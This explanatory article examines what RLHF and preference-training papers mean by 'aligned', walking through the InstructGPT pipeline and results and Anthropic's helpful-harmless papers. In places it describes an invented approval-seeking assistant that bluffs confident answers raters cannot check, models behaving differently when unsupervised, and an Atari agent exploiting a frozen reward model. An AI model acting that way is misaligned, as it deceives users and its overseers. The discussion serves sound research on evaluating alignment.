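# How RLHF and Preference-Optimization Papers Use the Word "Aligned"

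## What "aligned" can mean, and how preference training works

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to act as its builders or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces this concern to a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, in which the three laws that tie robots to their human operators turn out to have flaws, and to technical writers from Norbert Wiener (1960) onwards. The paper deals with agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, and its evidence comes largely from simple games and simulated motor control.

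A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Developers train such a model further on people's judgements of its answers, and papers that report this training now often call the resulting model "aligned". In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write what the second network scores highly.

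It is harder to pin down what a paper means when it calls a model "aligned". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, concedes that the definition of alignment has long been vague and that several proposals compete. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that the meaning shifts between domains and over time. This ambiguity matters because the same evidence does not support every meaning. A paper can have excellent evidence that its model is aligned in one sense and none in another.

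### What the word has meant

The most modest claim is that the model follows instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word, might respond with questions about Germany and Italy, because the text could plausibly continue as a list of questions. A model trained to follow instructions answers that the capital is Paris. *Foundations of Large Language Models* calls this training "instruction alignment". The claim is fairly easy to check by giving the model instructions with a visible requirement, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and counting how often the output meets it.

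A model can follow instructions and still write answers that nobody likes, so the claim that raters prefer its outputs is a separate one. The same textbook treats it under "human preference alignment". The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. The judge may be a person or, in many later papers, another language model. The win rate depends on the rival model, the prompts and the judges. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their hired labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They also note that the labelers did not write the prompts and so could misjudge what the user wanted.

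Other papers set out criteria and call a model aligned when it meets them. The usual list is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), from Askell and colleagues (2021). Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) object in *Scopes of Alignment* that much research and the leading model providers aim at these three generic values without regard to context. They would also consider what a model has to know for its intended purpose, and whether it serves a mass public, a small group or a pair of people. But criteria, unlike a win rate, set a standard that both outputs in a comparison can fail.

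"Aligned" can also simply mean that a model has been through post-training, which is all training after next-word pretraining. This use needs no measurement. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines base models as those without alignment tuning and aligned models as those with it, and gives Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the pair.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses the word the same way, and its experiments would make little sense if "aligned" were praise. The paper compares Meta's Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions and counts all four as aligned, including one trained only on demonstrations, without preference comparisons. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned versions heavily favored 7, and their answers strayed from an even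 spread by roughly ten times as much as the base model's, or more. The models also played hide-and-seek against an opponent that could read off their most likely hiding place. The larger base model's win rate was 51 percentage points above its loss rate, while the win rate of Meta's own Instruct version was 38 points below its loss rate. The Instruct version did worse because post-training had made it more predictable, not because of anyone's intentions or values.

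Two papers can agree on the facts and still differ on whether an Instruct model is "aligned", because they use the word for different things. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures "behavioral alignment", meaning how well a model predicts what people actually did. The base model predicts this better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison, so the paper counts instruction-tuned models as "less aligned". The differences are small (an average standardized difference of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models) but consistent in direction.

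The most demanding use of "aligned" describes what the system is trying to do. It goes back to Paul Christiano's essay "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property. The operator, or more generally the principal, is the person or organization on whose behalf the system acts. A system can fail to do what its operator wants and still be aligned in this sense. Christiano imagines a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts it as aligned because the mistake comes from a lack of knowledge and better knowledge would correct it.

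In the same year, Leike and colleagues defined alignment by behaviour. They described a solution to the problem as a policy that behaves in accordance with the user's intentions, where a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. The apple-buyer meets Christiano's but not Leike's, since the user did not intend to end up with apples. A system that does what the user intends, but only to gain approval, fails Christiano's from the start, though it meets Leike's for as long as the behaviour lasts.

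Christiano admits that his version has a weakness, because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system. He does rule out inferring the motive from the training objective, since natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet people pursue other things.

Both men co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, whose evaluation section shows how quickly the meaning of "aligned" can change. Ouyang and colleagues take Leike's definition as their aim, adopt the three HHH criteria as a practical framework, and then name labeler preference as their main metric. Each step is reasonable, but a reader who remembers only the first will think the metric measured intentions.

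### The training pipeline, step by step

RLHF starts from a base model. The recipe that Lambert calls canonical is the one from InstructGPT, and it has three steps.

In the first stage, people write demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with answers written by its labelers. The model is then trained to predict those answers word by word, much as in pretraining. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces a model, written π_SFT, that answers questions instead of continuing them.

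Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison has three parts: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "winner"), and the rejected response y_l (l for "loser").

These comparisons train the reward model. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it gives a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. To connect such numbers to human choices, researchers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

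probability that the labeler prefers y_w to y_l = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If both responses have the same score, the difference is 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 0.88.

Training then adjusts the reward model so as to make the choices that labelers actually made as probable as possible. That amounts to lowering the following quantity, averaged over all the recorded comparisons:

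loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here log is the natural logarithm. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the response the labeler preferred scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if that response scores 2 points lower, so the loss is largest when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes. A reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons don't show whether both answers in a pair are excellent or both are poor. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

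The reward model also predicts labelers' preferences imperfectly. The same team split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of the group they had not seen and 72% of the choices of the groups they had trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

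In the last step the language model writes its own responses to a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so as to make the following as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

The average is over the prompts x and the model's responses y. π is the language model during this training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y on prompt x. π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step, now frozen, gives to the same response. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the first-step model, weighted by the positive number β. With β = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points of reward, for a response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start, and about 0.69 points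 for one that has become a thousand times as likely. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, developers include the penalty in the reward itself. InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

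The penalty holds the model back because the reward measures what people like only approximately, and only for text resembling what the labelers saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way of keeping the model close to the training distribution. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows what can happen otherwise. Researchers froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising, while its real game score collapsed.

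Some preference-optimization methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, fit the language model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

RLHF is also a smaller part of post-training than it was in 2022. Lambert now describes it as one component, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program has verified, as in mathematics. Some recent recipes train several specialist models and then distil them into one; Kimi K3's developers used nine. This broadens the manufacturing sense of "aligned" further, because much of what separates a 2026 "aligned model" from its base model is practice at problems with checkable answers, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

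### Rewarding the right thing, and learning the right thing

The last formula contains only scores for responses and probabilities of responses. It has no term for why the model produces a response, so which responses a model produces and why it produces them are separate questions.

Alignment can be divided into two problems, reward specification and goal internalization. Reward specification concerns whether the training signal scores the behaviour its designers want. Goal internalization concerns whether the trained system comes to pursue what the signal was meant to express, even where the signal is absent. Leike and colleagues make a closely related distinction between aligning the reward model and aligning the policy. They argue that if aligned behaviour is possible, a correct reward function must exist in principle. Such a function could give reward only for histories in which the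 agent behaves as it should. Any policy that is optimal for this reward then behaves well with probability 1.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the word "optimal". Real training covers a limited number of situations and stops at a policy that does well in those. The same paper uses the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward the designers supplied and the reward the trained agent seems to be maximizing, and it acknowledges that an agent with a correct reward may still end up unaligned. It also lists the "absent supervisor" problem, in which an agent has an incentive to cheat when no one is watching, among those to solve.

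In an invented example, two assistants answer the same 1,000 prompts, which ask for things a rater can check, such as sums, spelling corrections and summaries of a page the rater has at hand. The helper writes what it expects will help the user, and the approval-seeker writes what it expects a rater to rate highly. On these prompts the two aims lead to the same answers, since a rater who can see that a sum is wrong will not reward it. Both assistants beat the same rival on 700 prompts, a win rate of 70%.

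A user provides 300 pages of contracts and letters and asks when a claim expires, but the documents do not settle the date. The helpful model replies that the date is uncertain and names the missing document. The approval-seeking model confidently gives a definite date, because a rater with only ten minutes will prefer that answer and cannot tell that it is a guess.

An observer could not have foreseen this from the win rate, because both kinds of assistant are equally likely to score 70%. The score therefore should not change the observer's odds that an assistant is the helper. Testing more prompts of the same sort would narrow the margin of error on the 70%, which is about 3 points either way at 1,000 prompts, but would not change those odds.

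Adding hard cases to the test does not help either if the same raters judge them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts resemble the contract question, and the helper wins 20 of those and the approval-seeker 40, while both still win 70% of the other 950. The helper's overall win rate is then 68.5%, below the approval-seeker's 70.5%, even though the helper is the better assistant. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would train the next model to bluff, so reward specification would have failed as well.

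Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. That assumption fails for a rater working alone on the contract question. For such work, they propose that trained assistants help people judge the outcome.

A real network may fit neither description, because it may have no single aim, only many habits that happened to earn reward. The example still shows what kind of further observation would be evidence about intent alignment.

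The most direct test is to ask questions whose answers the experimenters know but the raters cannot check, and to score the replies for accuracy. A single wrong reply proves little, since Christiano's apple-buyer makes honest mistakes too. The pattern of errors is more informative, because a helper's mistakes should not favor what raters would like to hear, while an approval-seeker's should. If the same model answers correctly when the question is reworded so that no reply is more flattering than another, ignorance is no longer a good explanation for its earlier mistake.

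Experimenters can also send the same request twice, once with signs that a rater will grade the reply and once with signs that nobody will. A change in behaviour would be strong evidence against the model being a helper. No change would be only weak evidence that it is one, because the model may have missed the cue or learned a habit of pleasing that persists when nobody is grading.

The remaining route is to look inside the network for what drives its choice of answer. Leike and colleagues list interpretability among five ways of earning trust in a trained agent, along with testing, design choices, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described their model as a black box whose beliefs they could not infer, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

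## InstructGPT (2022): aligned with user intent

Ouyang and colleagues released their InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, on 4 March 2022. The title mentions only instructions, but the abstract is about alignment. In it, they write that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and describe this as a lack of alignment with users. They present "an avenue for aligning language models with user intent" as a remedy.

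In the abstract, the team flatly calls the older models unaligned but describes InstructGPT only as a promising step toward alignment. Readers may still infer that if GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the starting point for InstructGPT, is unaligned because of its bad outputs, then a model with better outputs must be more aligned.

In the introduction, the team broadens Leike's behavioural definition. The user's intention includes explicit wishes, such as having the model follow an instruction, and implicit ones, such as getting truthful answers free of bias, toxicity and other harm. This works for most requests, but not when the user wants something harmful. Someone who asks how to shoplift has no unspoken wish for a harmless answer, so the developer has to choose between the user's intention and harmlessness. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, which explains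 much of what the safety tests later found.

### From a user's intention to a labeler's choice

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, read each prompt, inferred what its writer wanted, and skipped it if they couldn't tell. They did not know where the text would appear or who would read it. The team did not ask the customers whether the answers were what they had wanted. In the test set, 7.9% of the prompts were labeled "intent unclear".

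OpenAI picked these contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. For the first two tasks, the team applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its own judgements. The labelers who passed agreed with each other 73% of the time, as already mentioned. A second group from the same suppliers, which took no screening test and produced no training data, reached 77.3%. The team calls these rates quite high, and they are for such an open-ended task. But most comparisons had only one labeler, so the data rarely shows where others would have disagreed.

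The team then had to turn helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into criteria that labelers could judge. They measured truthfulness instead of honesty, and harm was also hard to measure. Labelers first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how somebody might use the text, so the team replaced it with narrower questions about whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content. The team also added public test sets for toxicity and bias.

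In the NeurIPS version, published later in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues made truthfulness part of their definition of "aligned". They call models aligned "if they are helpful, truthful, and harmless" and credit this definition to Askell and colleagues, who used "honest" instead of "truthful". In the main text of the March version, they had explained why truthfulness was only a stand-in for honesty. In the conference version, they left the elaboration to an appendix.

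The labelers' instructions for the training data also ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the team reversed the order because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. If anything, this mismatch should have made it harder for InstructGPT to win. Labelers in the evaluation could still prefer a much more helpful answer to one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

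### What the labelers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3 model in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). Both models have 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The abstract leads with the finding that labelers also preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

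GPT-3 was a weak baseline on such prompts because, as a base model, it often just continued the text. When a prompt asked for a shopping list from a recipe, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step. When another asked, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas.

The team therefore also tested GPT-3 with a "few-shot" prefix, text placed before the request to make the model more likely to answer it. Two authors each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose one. Against this version, InstructGPT's share fell to 71% (±4 points), so the prefix raised GPT-3's share from 15% to 29% without any further training. A good part of the 85% thus reflects whether the model attempted the task at all. The labelers' more specific ratings fit this reading, as they rated InstructGPT as more often attempting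 the right task and following explicit constraints.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the preference was about as strong both on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and among the unscreened labelers. The reward models were also nearly as accurate at predicting the choices of labelers they had not trained on, with 69.6% against 72.4% for those they had (an appendix swaps these two figures). The drop should have been larger if the training had captured only the quirks of particular people. But all these labelers came through the same suppliers, and the researchers wrote their instructions, so the results don't show how the customers themselves, or people with other backgrounds, would have judged.

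The choice of prompts also affects the win rates. The team trained two more GPT-3 models on FLAN and T0, large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Academic collections favor tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, whereas about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The win rates therefore describe how well a model suited OpenAI's customers at the time, a narrower group than "users".

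### Truthfulness

According to the introduction, InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results section, where the team calls the improvements that human raters found on the same questions "small but significant".

The scoring may be part of the explanation. Humans rated the answers, and specially trained models also marked them automatically. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who helped create TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains. On those metrics, the largest InstructGPT scored 69% with the standard prompt and GPT-3 scored 25%. The charts in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, show 41% for InstructGPT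 and 22% for GPT-3, which is close to double and may be where the phrase came from. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues write only that InstructGPT gives such answers "more often".

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did not improve on truthfulness. Human raters scored it slightly below a GPT-3 of the same size, even though they strongly preferred its outputs overall. The abstract's first result is that people preferred this model to a far larger one, and the next sentence describes "InstructGPT models" in general as more truthful.

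The other measure of truthfulness used closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the source text. These tasks accounted for about 12% of the test prompts. In these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

It is less clear that the preference step caused this improvement. OpenAI also trained a model on the labelers' demonstrations alone, and in its charts that model made things up in only 8% of cases, compared with 17% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, and the announcement doesn't explain the difference.) Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the demonstration-only model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons, even though, on these figures, InstructGPT made things up about twice as often.

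The comparison is limited because labelers wrote short demonstrations, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for contractor-written prompts, and a model that imitates short answers has less room to make things up. It is also not an exact before-and-after comparison, since the RLHF run started from a more lightly trained version of the demonstration model. The order was different on TruthfulQA, where the demonstration-only model scored 21%, no better than GPT-3, so the preference step does seem to have helped there. The evidence on truthfulness is mixed, so anyone who claims that preference training made the model more truthful needs to name the test.

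### Toxicity and bias

The abstract reports that InstructGPT produces less toxic output. According to the introduction, the reduction is about 25% when the prompt asks the model to be respectful, a condition the abstract omits.

The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for the model to continue. An automatic service called Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. The team ran the test in three ways: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The team chose more toxic openings than is usual for this test, so all the scores are high.

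| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Its average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's with the respectful instruction (the 25% figure refers to the number of toxic outputs) and 40% higher with the offensive one. Labelers found the same pattern as in the first two rows when they rated continuations of 1,729 openings with and without the respectful instruction.

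GPT-3's toxicity scores barely changed between no instruction and the respectful one, and rose moderately with the offensive one. InstructGPT's fell a good deal with the respectful instruction and rose a good deal with the offensive one. The simplest explanation is that training made the model better at following instructions of either kind. This benefits a developer who puts a respectful instruction in front of every request, but it is almost no evidence that the model is harmless, because the same skill produces the worst score in the table when the instruction is offensive.

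InstructGPT did better on only one of the narrower questions about harm, whether a response was appropriate for a customer assistant. Sexual content, violent content and the other harms appeared too rarely in responses to customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference, and OpenAI describes the rates as equally low for both models.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a string of similar questions, which were unhelpful and therefore harmless. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice, which the team attributes to training data that prioritized helpfulness. In a write-up by Scale AI (2022), lead author Long Ouyang also cautions that nothing stops the model from following harmful instructions.

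For bias, the team used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If p is the model's relative probability of producing the first sentence, the measure is the entropy of the choice in bits:

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

An even split (p = 0.5) gives 1, which counts as unbiased. An 80/20 split gives 0.72, and complete certainty gives 0. On Winogender, a set of such pairs about gender and occupation, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. When instructed to be respectful and unbiased, GPT-3 rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT fell to 0.696. On CrowS-Pairs, a larger set covering several kinds of stereotype, the same instruction lowered InstructGPT's average from 0.413 to 0.243.

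By this measure, asking InstructGPT for unbiased text made it more biased. The measure is crude because it captures how strongly a model prefers one sentence over another, but not which one it prefers. A model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always chose the stereotype. The paper notes that the instructed models seem more certain of their choices whether or not those choices are stereotyped. Its introduction says that bias did not improve, but the abstract's list of results omits bias.

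### The "alignment tax"

RLHF also lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on several public test sets, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance from aligning a model an "alignment tax". They worry that if the tax is high, developers will prefer models that are "unaligned but more capable".

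Their remedy was the extra pretraining term in the objective, which worked better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a test on the smallest model, even a penalty weight a hundred times the usual one did not restore the lost performance. On DROP, the pretraining term recovered most of the loss when the prompt included example passages. GPT-3 scored 35.3, the RLHF model without the term 27.8, and the RLHF model with it 33.3. Without examples, the term recovered little of the loss, and the scores were 27.5, 13.1 and 15.2. The abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" fits only the scores with examples. In the results section, the team acknowledges that InstructGPT still lags on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

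In the phrase "alignment tax", alignment means the training procedure. An "unaligned" model in this sense is one that has not gone through it.

The team slips from this sense into a stronger one when it calls the cost of increasing alignment modest. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second.) As evidence of the benefit, the team points out that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. That is a good argument for spending money on RLHF, but the improvement was in helpfulness, as labelers judged it on customers' prompts. The toxicity and bias results give no reason to think that the models also became more harmless.

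### Whose intentions, and which problems

The March paper has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which discusses the question more openly than most of the papers that later borrowed its method. It traces the model's behaviour to several groups. The labelers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat. The customers supplied the prompts, and their interests could differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from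 a waitlist that had begun with its own employees.

The team does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and considers it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once. In discussing open questions, it cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets. The team writes that it chose "inferred user intention" for simplicity. In practice, contractors inferred this intention from customers' prompts, following rules the researchers had written.

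The limitations section describes the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They still make up facts and produce toxic, biased, sexual and violent text without being asked to. The team thinks perhaps their greatest limitation is that they usually do what the user says even when this could lead to harm. The word "fully" suggests that the models are mostly aligned and safe, which the toxicity and bias results don't support.

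The team also defends the whole approach, arguing that improving the alignment of existing systems teaches researchers what works and what doesn't, whereas earlier alignment research had been mostly theory or toy problems. The experiments support this, since nobody could have worked out from theory that the toxicity gain would need a respectful prompt. The team admits that the approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but regards RLHF as a building block for methods that might one day handle them. This limitation is a serious problem for the word "aligned", because a labeler can judge a short story or a list of ideas fairly well but may have no way of judging work beyond human ability.

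The conference version moves "Who are we aligning to?" to an appendix. Its main text keeps the defence of working on current systems but omits the admission about superhuman ones. Page limits may well explain both changes, but they leave the main text with a firmer definition of "aligned" and fewer qualifications. The sentence that the models are neither fully aligned nor fully safe remains.

### Which meaning the results support

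The evidence is strongest for "aligned" in the sense used in the title, following instructions. The labelers' ratings show directly that InstructGPT does this far better than GPT-3, and the toxicity scores incidentally support the same conclusion. The claim that raters prefer its outputs is about as well supported, for raters and prompts like those in the study. InstructGPT is also "aligned" in the sense that it has been post-trained, which needs no evidence.

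InstructGPT's results on the criteria are mixed. The model is more helpful than GPT-3 and more truthful on most of the tests, but it is more harmless only when prompted to show restraint. The team did not call it aligned without qualification, and could not have done so under the conference version's own definition.

Whether InstructGPT is "aligned with user intent" depends on what "aligned" means. In Leike's behavioural sense, the results support the claim that InstructGPT does what the user seems to want more often than GPT-3 does on ordinary requests. Christiano, a co-author, defines alignment by what the model is trying to do, which the results don't show.

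The finding closest to that question is about generalization. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT wrote the French frog story and answered questions about programs. The team concludes that the models "retain some alignment" on tasks with hardly any direct supervision. This would matter if it holds, because people cannot supervise a model on everything it does.

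The evidence for it is thin, however. The team did not measure these behaviours quantitatively, and it chose prompts that would illustrate them, though it did not select among the outputs. The model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. When asked for the frog story in Swedish, it wrote almost entirely in English but kept the Swedish word for frog. Its answer in the paper's main code example is not quite right, and GPT-3 answers the same question about half the time. OpenAI describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

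If the generalization is real and reliable, it would show that the model had learned something broader than a set of English task types, roughly to carry out requests. But both the helper and the approval-seeker from the earlier example would write the French story, because any rater who reads French can see whether it is there.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes hedges on questions with an obvious answer. When a prompt asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed possible outcomes. The team suspects that such hedging comes partly from its instructions to labelers, which told them to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). The reward model would then have learned the labelers' preference for cautious wording and passed it on to InstructGPT.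 If so, the reward itself favored caution where the user needed a plain reply.

In another failure, the model supplied several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The team explains this one differently, suspecting that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Both examples came from prompts chosen to show mistakes, so they don't indicate how often either happens. The InstructGPT study did not run the necessary experiment, which would vary what labelers reward, or what they can check, and see whether the model's answers change.

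## Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless papers (2021–2022)

The criteria helpful, honest and harmless, which Ouyang and colleagues adopted and many later papers have repeated, come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Anthropic released it in December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT paper. Askell and colleagues explicitly define "aligned" by these criteria. An AI is "aligned", they write, "if it is, in three words, helpful, honest, and harmless". The abstract defines "aligned with human values" the same way.

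They are just as open about the definition's weaknesses. They chose the three words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what they want from an aligned AI. But they call the criteria "subtle and ambiguous" and expect them to conflict, for example when a user wants help with something harmful. They also say that what counts as harm depends on the person, the culture and the situation, and that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how they define alignment and how much of it they have achieved. They write of their own models that "we are not claiming to have achieved this goal!"

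An appendix to "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) defines alignment more abstractly, as the degree of overlap between how two agents rank outcomes. An assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people would probably be highly aligned with them, because it would always try to act in their interests. This is close to Christiano's definition, and it also allows an aligned assistant to make honest mistakes.

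Askell and colleagues call this account "still vague". They say it leaves open whether the rankings that matter are people's preferences, their idealized preferences or their wellbeing. It also leaves open whether those people are users, developers or all of humanity, and how to combine rankings that differ. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no single AI can be maximally aligned with two different people.

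The main text mostly describes behaviour that a tester can check, such as asking follow-up questions or politely refusing to help build a bomb. The appendix discusses what the assistant is trying to do, which the 2021 experiments didn't measure.

### The 2021 tests

Askell and colleagues' main method was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request to a language model. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, and a model that continues the text tends to respond in the same way. Askell and colleagues did not yet train an assistant with RLHF.

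To test the result, the team wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. About fifty each covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the rest covered other behaviour. A model passed a question if seeing it raised the probability of the better answer by a larger factor than that of the worse one. The invented conversations improved the scores, especially for larger models. But even without those conversations, larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, since the team had not tried to separate alignment from ability.

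The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation. They acknowledge that whether an answer is honest depends on the model's knowledge, which their test doesn't account for. An item that always counts "I'm not sure" as the better answer rewards modesty even when the model could have answered correctly.

Contractors also chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. Their preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters, but they saw little difference between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally capable, and suspect that the contractors had too little instruction and a reason to hurry. If so, a tie in a preference test may only mean that the raters missed a difference between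 the models.

### Letting crowdworkers define the words

Anthropic applied RLHF to the same goal in April 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

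The workers did this in two tasks. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), such as helping to plan a bank robbery. They chose the *more harmful* reply, and training treated the other as the preferred one.

Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. They let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit" because they wanted to evaluate a training technique, not prescribe values. They call the question they studied "technical alignment" and say that researchers alone should not decide how deployed AI systems should behave.

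The comparisons came in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if the 2021 conversations preceded each request | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

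These comparisons became known as the HH-RLHF dataset, which other researchers later used, including for DPO. Only about 27% of them concern harm, and none of those involve the later RLHF models.

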